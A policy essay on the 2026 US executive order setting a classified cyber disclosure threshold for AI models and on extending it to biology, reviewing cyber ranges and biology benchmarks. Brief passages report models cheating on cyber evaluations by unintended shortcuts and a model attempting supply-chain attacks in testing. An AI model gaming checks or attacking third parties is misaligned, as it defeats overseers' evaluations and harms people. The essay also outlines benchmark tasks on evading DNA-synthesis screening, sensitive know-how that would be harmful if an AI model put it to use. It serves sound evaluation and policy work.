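# Extending AI disclosure thresholds from cyber to biological and other dangerous capabilities

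## The cyber threshold and the proposal to extend it

A disclosure threshold is a measured level of AI capability at which a developer should tell the government, chosen partners or the public about a model, or give them access to it. The United States began building one for hacking in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, federal agencies measure the cyber capabilities of AI models on a secret benchmark. A model that reaches a set level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.

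Some researchers want to extend the cyber disclosure threshold to other dangers, especially biological weapons. Whether that could work depends on how well anyone can measure those dangers, what should happen when a measurement is high, and who should be told.

### Benchmarks, thresholds and uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For a cyber benchmark, the tasks might be to find known flaws in programs, and the score might be the share of those flaws that a model finds. Testers can easily repeat the benchmark on every new model, which makes it tempting to base a rule on the score.

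A capability threshold is the level at which somebody has decided in advance to act differently. A benchmark score alone does not determine that level. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Musheno distinguishes impressive skills from dangerous ones. He defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm, and as significantly dangerous when more people can then do the harm, or can do it faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less chance of detection. Whoever sets a threshold is therefore claiming that models above it can do the tasks and that doing the tasks removes something that used to stop people. A benchmark score is evidence only for the claim that models can do the tasks.

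Specialists usually frame the other claim as uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. Developers have adopted the idea through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreed threshold in its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concerns models that significantly help non-experts to create biological threats, compared with other baseline resources. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 30 of 100 complete it with a model. The uplift is ten percentage points, a relative increase of 50%. If the search-engine group had also managed 30, the model would have added nothing, even if its answers looked expert.

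Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent cyber tool once someone connects it to an automated system with access to real infrastructure. A low score may therefore mean a weak model or inadequate elicitation. Safeguards, the refusals and filters that limit what users can get from a model, also affect scores. If testers leave them on, a refusal counts as a failure, and the score describes what an ordinary user gets rather than what the model could do for someone who had found a way round the refusals.

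A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Two models that score 97% and 99% may differ enormously on harder work that the benchmark does not contain. Every new model then passes a threshold set on that benchmark, so passing is no longer informative, and an agency that wants a higher bar has no test to base it on.

### Why hacking came first

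Cyber came first largely because of one model. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, which could detect highly complex software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by the time Trump signed the order, Anthropic was crediting the model with thousands of discoveries. The company had given selected businesses and government agencies early access so that they could find vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers did. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by staff at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, calls this an ad hoc success and argues that it worked only because a single company chose to behave responsibly.

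The White House responded within weeks. By early May its officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. That month Trump nearly issued an order whose draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Trump pulled it over concerns that such a long review would make American labs less competitive with China. The June version kept most of the draft's structure but cut the review to 30 days.

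The nature of hacking also made its threshold the easiest to write. A model can find a vulnerability, write code that exploits it and run that code entirely on a computer, so a computer-based test can come fairly close to a real attack. In biology, SecureBio points out, a user still needs materials and equipment, and has to make the laboratory work succeed. SecureBio expects danger there to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. Cybersecurity experts, by contrast, had been describing the milestones for years before Mythos reached them.

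### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The procedure takes up less than a page of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 assigns the work, with a 60-day deadline, to three cabinet members: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and several White House officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser.

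Under Section 3(a), they must first build and maintain "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They must also determine the threshold at which a model should become a covered frontier model, and they are to share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The next sentence is badly drafted. It assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others. But the sentence before it mentions both determining a threshold and designating a model, and the phrase could refer to either. Most readers have taken it to mean designating a model, including Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* and the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists,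 2026) takes it to mean both, so that the director sets the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check on either. Her reading fits the text at least as well as the narrower one.

The choice of the NSA is easy to defend for hacking, which is the agency's own field, but would be harder to defend for virology. If Section 3(a) were extended to biology and otherwise left unchanged, the NSA's director would decide whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

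Section 3(b) turns to the developers. The three secretaries must design a voluntary framework with them, and it has to offer three things:

- A developer can ask the government to determine whether a model still under development meets the designation.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property.
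- It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends with the model's release to "other trusted partners", so the public launch may come later. The order elsewhere lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the likely recipients.

All of this describes what developers "would be able to" do. Designation by itself does not require a developer to do anything. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 3 also does not specify what happens if government testers find something alarming on day 20. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noticed this on the day of the signing.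 In his contribution to Rosen and O'Brien, he asked that the final framework specify how companies will act on the findings before they pass a model on.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. It also notes that the order never defines "covered frontier model". The definition was to come from the benchmark and the threshold, which are secret.

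### A finished framework that nobody has published

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and staff were to review the final version with companies the next day. The order makes the benchmarking process secret but does not classify the framework, and outside observers had expected to read it. They were still waiting on 10 September, when CBS News checked, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

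The few public details of the framework come from unnamed people who were briefed on the August White House meetings or familiar with the discussions. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks", and it excludes open models. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to bring models close to public release rather than early-stage ones.

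If that account is right, the order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities but leaves "national security risks" undefined, and that phrase could cover a model's knowledge of pathogens. An official who read the framework broadly could therefore already ask to examine a model for biological capabilities. That would still not amount to a threshold, because no one, including the developer, could tell in advance which models it covered.

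### Three acts that all go by the name of disclosure

People use the word "disclosure" for three acts. A developer can tell the government about a model, with or without letting officials try it. The government can tell others what it found. The developer can also release the model, to a few partners or to everyone. People discussing the order tend to treat these as one act, but a rule can require one without requiring the others.

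OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June shows two of them happening separately. The company first showed officials its plans and what the models could do. Then, at the government's request, it limited the initial release to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI described both steps in its launch announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios also reports that OpenAI had been working with the administration on its own initiative since before the government intervened against Anthropic earlier that month. This suggests that developers find it easiest to accept telling officials about a model.

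That intervention shows what can happen when the government has a finding but no settled way to communicate it. Anthropic had released a model called Fable to the public, and officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. According to SecureBio, officials raised these concerns in informal, back-channel talks. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. This happened within weeks of an order that disclaims any licensing requirement. Section 3 is voluntary, but the government has other powers to restrict models.

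Section 3 provides well for a developer that wants to inform the government, and for early release to partners. It addresses the government's own findings only in the clause about sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it does not mention Congress or the public.

Early notice to the government carries over from cyber to biology fairly easily, but early release to trusted partners may not carry over at all. A hospital's security team that receives a model early can use it to find and repair flaws, which is the purpose of early release, though Ferren doubts that under-resourced operators will patch fast enough. A public health laboratory that received a model with dangerous biological knowledge would have no comparable patch to apply. It might learn something about which threats to prepare for, but vaccines and stockpiles take far longer than 30 days to produce,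 and every additional recipient is another place from which the capability could leak.

### The proposal to extend the threshold

No published government text, including the order itself, promises to add other capabilities once benchmarks mature, or on any other condition. The accompanying fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a measure for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 prioritizes national security assessments and biosecurity, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. But those are general aims, and they don't set a level at which a developer would report a result. The unpublished framework could conceivably contain a promise to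 add other capabilities, but nobody who has described its contents has mentioned one.

The nearest official step came on 29 September, when Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The accord names biosecurity and chemical threats. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to check themselves through internal controls, a team to verify those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures requires a company to tell the government that a model has crossed a threshold. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. The resulting deadlines concern auditors, board committees and internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on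 Thursday*.

The proposal to extend the threshold comes from outside government. Bearman made it within hours of the signing, in the same IAPS commentary. He wrote that decisions about which models count as covered should take into account capabilities beyond cyber, naming chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities and "autonomous R&D acceleration", the ability of models to speed up research and development, including the development of better AI. He argued that if the government looks only at hacking, it may learn of another danger only after it has arrived.

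The industry practices that the Frontier Model Forum has described already include assessments for CBRN weapons and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour, alongside cyber assessments. But developers use the results for their own purposes. The Forum's members agreed that their biosafety threshold should mainly inform decisions about further risk assessment or safeguards. A company that crosses it by mistake loses some time on extra testing. If crossing the same threshold triggered a report to the NSA and a 30-day review, a mistake would have more serious consequences, and developers might want to set the threshold elsewhere.

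In the same commentary, Bearman's colleague Joe O'Brien identified a separate difficulty raised by the acceleration of AI research. Companies deploy their most capable models internally first, often long before any public release, and may keep some in-house permanently, partly to speed up their own research. The access window in Section 3 counts back from a release to partners, so a model that stays in-house has no date to count from. O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider internal models explicitly, but the reported advice to companies in August was instead to bring models close to release.

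Nguyen would also extend the designation beyond hacking. In his contribution to Ferren and Nguyen, he proposes that it cover whole AI systems that perform at the state of the art in autonomous operations, cyber operations or scientific reasoning. He acknowledges that too narrow a definition would let companies release dangerous capabilities without evaluation, while too broad a definition would overwhelm the few people able to evaluate them. Advocates of extension have given the second risk too little attention. An agency that must assess every strong model on hacking, pathogens, chemistry and AI research within 30 days may do all four badly, and Bearman himself reports that outside evaluators have struggled to reach conclusions in the time companies allow them.

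SecureBio expects a "Bio Mythos", a model that crosses into dangerous biological capability, and fears that officials will then improvise as they did over Fable, in a field where they understand the danger less. It wants to start by putting the means of measuring that capability in place beforehand. Independent evaluators would get proper access to models. To encourage this, the government would buy or deploy only models that have had an independent biological evaluation, and developers that test early and fix what they find would get some protection from liability. Technical bodies would standardise the tests so that scores are comparable across models. Developers would by default keep advanced biological capabilities from users whose identity they have not verified.

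SecureBio does not ask the NSA to designate anything, and leaves open who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should follow. Bearman wants the government to weigh biology in its designations now, with whatever evidence it has, while SecureBio wants better evidence first. The two approaches could proceed together, but they carry different risks. Designating models on weak evidence may flag harmless ones or give false comfort about dangerous ones. If the government waits for good tests, dangerous models could arrive first. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, leans towards urgency and argues that clear triggers for action are needed alongside voluntary safeguards before a crisis.

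Which models a trigger catches depends heavily on the test it uses, as SecureBio's own examples show. BioTIER tests a model's safeguards by checking whether it consistently declines dangerous biological requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could pass and still have the knowledge that a capability threshold is supposed to catch. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index is closer to what a threshold would need because it combines several benchmarks of biological skill into one score. But some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added refusals, so a fixed cutoff on the index could miss a more capable model.

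A reader commenting on the essay asked how anyone would prove that a higher score on the index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at passing structured tests.

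## Evidence from cyber tests

It is easier in hacking than in biology to find out whether a higher test score means more danger in the real world. Because hacking happens largely on computers, testers can hide a string of characters in a protected part of a system and check automatically whether a model has retrieved it. They don't have to judge whether an answer merely sounds expert. They can also build the test network from the same software that companies use and reset it cheaply between runs. In the hardest test that the British government has described publicly, the best model's median successful run cost $168.

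Early cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver finds a hidden string by exploiting a flaw that the organisers planted. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, stopped relying on adapted public puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI now builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through over many steps. It also keeps a large set of narrower tasks, because two or three ranges are too few to show a trend.

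### Measuring models against human experts

In each narrow task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's success rate across the tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes of expert time, though the model itself may be faster or slower.

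In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded either trend. AISI could not tell whether the results marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

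Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures are fairly close, but all three groups used the time-horizon method, so a flaw in it could skew all three results.

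By May 2026 AISI's narrow tasks were too easy for the newest models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI could say that the model's time horizon was long, but it had no harder tasks to measure how long.

AISI makes the tasks artificially difficult by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, although it allows up to 100 million on its ranges. The low limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. That is sensible for tracking a trend but not for setting a threshold, because a government deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what a well-funded attacker could get from it. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how difficult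 a task models can solve and how quickly the most advanced models appear to improve. A disclosure threshold would therefore have to specify a computing budget as well as a score, and the budget should probably be generous.

Automatic checking also has a gap, because it confirms that a model obtained the hidden string but the model may have used a shortcut that the testers never intended. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Experts therefore have to examine how models succeeded, so the tests cost more than the price of a run.

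### The Last Ones

One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, starting after the attacker has gained initial access. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps is useful for a threshold because testers can see models getting closer to completing the attack before any model does.

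By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones, but the first solution of Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

Designating models by name is awkward if a developer keeps training a model after officials have examined it, because the public version may be stronger than the one they tested. The rules have to specify how much a model can change before it needs another test.

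Success on either range might not carry over to real attacks. The builders had arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain that led to the goal, so a solution was certain to exist. AISI also acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

### Zero Energy

AISI removed the planted route in its next major test. It spent five months on a range called "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, strict controls on administrators' access, and automated protection on its machines. AISI told the models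 to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no hints.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved the range. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but progress still exceeded them.

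A misconfiguration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. They had access to internal systems that they should have had to reach by first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no login credentials. The test therefore began partway through an attack, from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The mistake weakens any claim that the models could break into such a company from outside. It matters less for the comparison between models, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position and failed anyway.

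No human defenders were watching the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly inside a simulation. The network was small and had no real users or old systems that had built up over time. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. Some of these simplifications helped the models, but others may have left out weaknesses that an attacker would find in a real company.

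AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for measuring capability. It found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Developers cannot enforce refusals on copies that other people control. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

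In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, and the simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones.

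Zero Energy is strong evidence of what the models can do alone, but only indirect evidence of how much they would help a human attacker, which AISI did not measure. This gap matters less for hacking than it would for biology, because a model that can carry out most of an attack by itself removes much of the need for a skilled person. AISI says that steering the model could improve on these results, but it did not test what a moderately skilled attacker could achieve that way.

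The success rate on the Zero Energy cyber range went from zero for one model to 100% for the next, and only time and cost still distinguish the models that solve it. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An agency could keep using a range after models solve it by tracking these figures, since a faster and cheaper attack is easier to repeat against many targets.

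### Real systems with no planted flaw

The security company Irregular's benchmark, FrontierCyber, uses real systems as targets, including phones, routers, databases and hosted services. For each challenge, the testers specify the system, the model's starting position and the outcome it must achieve, such as reading a protected file. They don't plant a flaw or suggest a route. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that this combines the realism of searching for flaws in the wild with conditions that testers can repeat for another model.

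Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, or whether it has a solution. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features of the target, such as how closely experts have examined its code, how strong its defences are and how many steps an attack would probably take. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, then checks its predictions against the models' results.

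Models also get credit for partial progress, which testers detect with hidden markers. For instance, they install an app with a unique name on a phone. A model confined to the phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn that name, so if the name appears in its reasoning, it has probably got past one of the phone's protections. Automated checks confirm full solutions, and experts help interpret partial ones.

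Irregular used this benchmark in its work with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark. The success rates by band were as follows:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

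The overall improvement is clear, but success did not fall steadily from one difficulty band to the next, as it should have if the difficulty predictions were good. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this may be noise, but a threshold set at "solves a third of Hard challenges" would rest on a label that did not reliably track difficulty for either model. Irregular recommends judging capability by results across the whole suite, and an agency would be wise to do the same.

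Irregular's smaller, well-defined tasks show another way a single score can mislead. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the evasion tasks measure what their name suggests, GPT-6 Astra improved little in one of the skills it would need against human defenders, which Zero Energy did not include.

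### Comparing scores with real vulnerabilities

If test scores reflect real ability, models that score well should also find important flaws outside the tests. Mythos Preview broadly fits this pattern. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Anthropic credited it with thousands of discoveries. That count is the company's own and partly reflects how many people were using the model to look for flaws, but AISI also notes that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

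FrontierCyber allows a closer comparison because both OpenAI models faced the same targets. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra, the higher-scoring model, found and exploited several zero-days, meaning flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify. They included real flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. The benchmark partly rewards finding such flaws, so these results are not fully independent confirmation of the higher score, but they do show that the model's skill is not limited to artificial puzzles.

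Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. The target may not be using the vulnerable code, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. In the browser case, Irregular had switched off a protective layer, so the flaw alone would not have compromised a normally configured browser. Most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British government's science department (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), similarly warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

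The scores are therefore good evidence that a model can find and exploit real weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it could complete an attack on a well-defended organisation. This evidence is enough to justify early notice to the government, particularly as OpenAI had itself rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. A security team can confirm a new software flaw on its own machine and report it to the maker. Biosecurity researchers cannot check their benchmarks this way, because nobody should let a model help produce a dangerous pathogen to validate a score.

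### Keeping the tests ahead of the models

Models soon solved cyber tests that had been difficult for them. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on the hard tier of the company's smaller tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late that autumn. Within about a month, models went from never solving The Last Ones to solving it in most attempts. AISI spent longer building Zero Energy than many companies take between major model releases, and GPT-6 Astra solved it on the first try.

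A test can also lose its value because its answers become public. ExploitBench gives models known flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, along with their patches and debugging tools. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that a high score does not show that a model can discover flaws independently. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the flaws before, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. The model scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two versions may score success slightly differently, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Even on the version with newer flaws, the model found and used two zero-days during the test.

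A test can stop being useful before any model scores 100%. *CyberGym* contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, and its main task is to reproduce a flaw from a written description and the program's code. The security company depthfirst considers this level saturated and explains in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that some of the remaining failures come from the testing software rather than the model's limitations. An agency waiting for a perfect score could therefore wait indefinitely, even after the benchmark had stopped distinguishing between the best models.

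Even a mature cyber benchmark must therefore be replaced regularly. The executive order allows for this because it tells agencies to maintain a benchmarking process without tying them to one test. But replacement makes a fixed pass mark hard to defend. Irregular dates each version of FrontierCyber and warns that even runs on the same version in June and September are not comparable, because flaws that were secret in June may be public by September. A score of 40% could therefore reflect less skill in September than in June.

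An agency could keep the threshold at roughly the same level of capability by testing an older model alongside each new one. Suppose it has decided that a particular model marks the level at which developers should notify the government. Whenever it introduces a harder test, it runs that model again under current conditions and makes its new score the pass mark. AISI and Irregular did part of this when they ran GPT-5.6 Sol beside the Astra models. The method works only if testers keep access to the older model and that model scores above zero on the new test, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do on Zero Energy.

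AISI is rebuilding Zero Energy. Mathur says the next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI also said in May that it was working on adding active defences to its cyber tests, which would begin to test whether models can succeed when someone is trying to stop them.

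## Evidence from computer-based tests of biological capability

Tests of biological capability have no equivalent of the hidden string that confirms a successful hack in a cyber test, and there is no record of real attacks to compare scores with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so estimates of the risk depend on specialists' judgement. Testers can cheaply ask every new model questions that only an experienced biologist should be able to answer, or set it tasks that a biologist would do at a computer. The best models already outscore the experts on most of these tests.

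### Questions about laboratory work

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Many concern experiments that have gone wrong, and they draw on knowledge that people usually gain through laboratory work. SecureBio chose methods that could serve harmful as well as beneficial research, but left out overtly hazardous material. To get credit, a model must pick out all the correct statements in a list, so random guessing on a list of five would succeed about 3% of the time. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields.

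Models passed that level some time ago. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports how 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 scored on eight tests. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3, the top scorer at the end of it, did twice as well as the expert virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test and outperformed every expert who had taken it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. More capable models have come out since, so the best attainable score is probably higher now.

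SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 three companion tests. It scored 56.2% on standard methods of molecular biology and 64.7% on work with the human pathogens that a panel of experts considered most open to misuse. It scored 53.2% on 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It outscored the experts on all three tests, apart from one who had answered only two questions, and earlier OpenAI models had done the same. The tests can still rank models because the scores leave plenty of room for improvement. But outscoring every expert no longer distinguishes a new model from an old one, and several generations of OpenAI models would already have crossed a disclosure threshold set at that level on these tests.

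ProtocolQA, originally a multiple-choice test from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model can identify what is wrong with a laboratory procedure or how to fix it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with expert scores. The model outperformed or roughly matched the experts on all six tests that Google had reported, including ProtocolQA. The multiple-choice version is therefore of little use for assessing the models of 2026. OpenAI has rewritten the questions so that a model must supply the answer itself. OpenAI's own TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their laboratory practice, which a model is less likely to have read in a published paper.

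### Tasks that a model carries out

A model working as an agent with software tools and web access can do some of a biologist's computer work, not just answer questions about it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three such tasks. The first is to design short pieces of DNA that a company could manufacture and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. The second is to redesign the pieces so that they get past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. The third is to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. Software scores each result from 0 to 1 against fixed criteria, with credit for partial success.

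Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times per task. For comparison, they paid biologists who had a doctorate, or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. Each biologist had up to five hours per task. The scores below exclude attempts the model refused.

| | DNA design | Getting past screening | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
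| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | refused all | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

GPT-5.5 later matched or exceeded GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but did not set a record on any of them. Models did best on tasks with published instructions. The screening task has none, and most models that attempted it scored lower on it, though Gemini's score of 0.78 is still far above the experts' average.

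The expert scores are a weak baseline. Experts designing DNA would normally use dedicated software or work by hand, but Liu and colleagues made them write code, which several did badly. The experts' scores also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39 on the screening task, well above the experts' average of 0.22, but ranked only at the 54th percentile of the 13 experts. Six of them must therefore have done at least as well, and most of the others must have scored close to zero. A rule triggered when a model beats the average expert would set a lower bar than it seems to.

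### Prompts from an attacker's point of view

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most biological question sets for covering scattered topics without following the steps an attacker would have to take. A model might fail 75% of the questions while the 25% it answers correctly provide fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. The paper also points out that a small extremist group would ask more basic questions than a state laboratory, and that some parts of an attack, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection, aren't biology.

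The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark contains 1,010 prompts arranged by the stages of an attack with bacteria. The developers kept prompts that an ordinary web search does not easily answer, so a good response suggests some uplift over a search engine. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which 15 specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations rated one open model's answers for accuracy, completeness and danger, among other things. Because the experts act as graders, there is no human score to compare with the model's.

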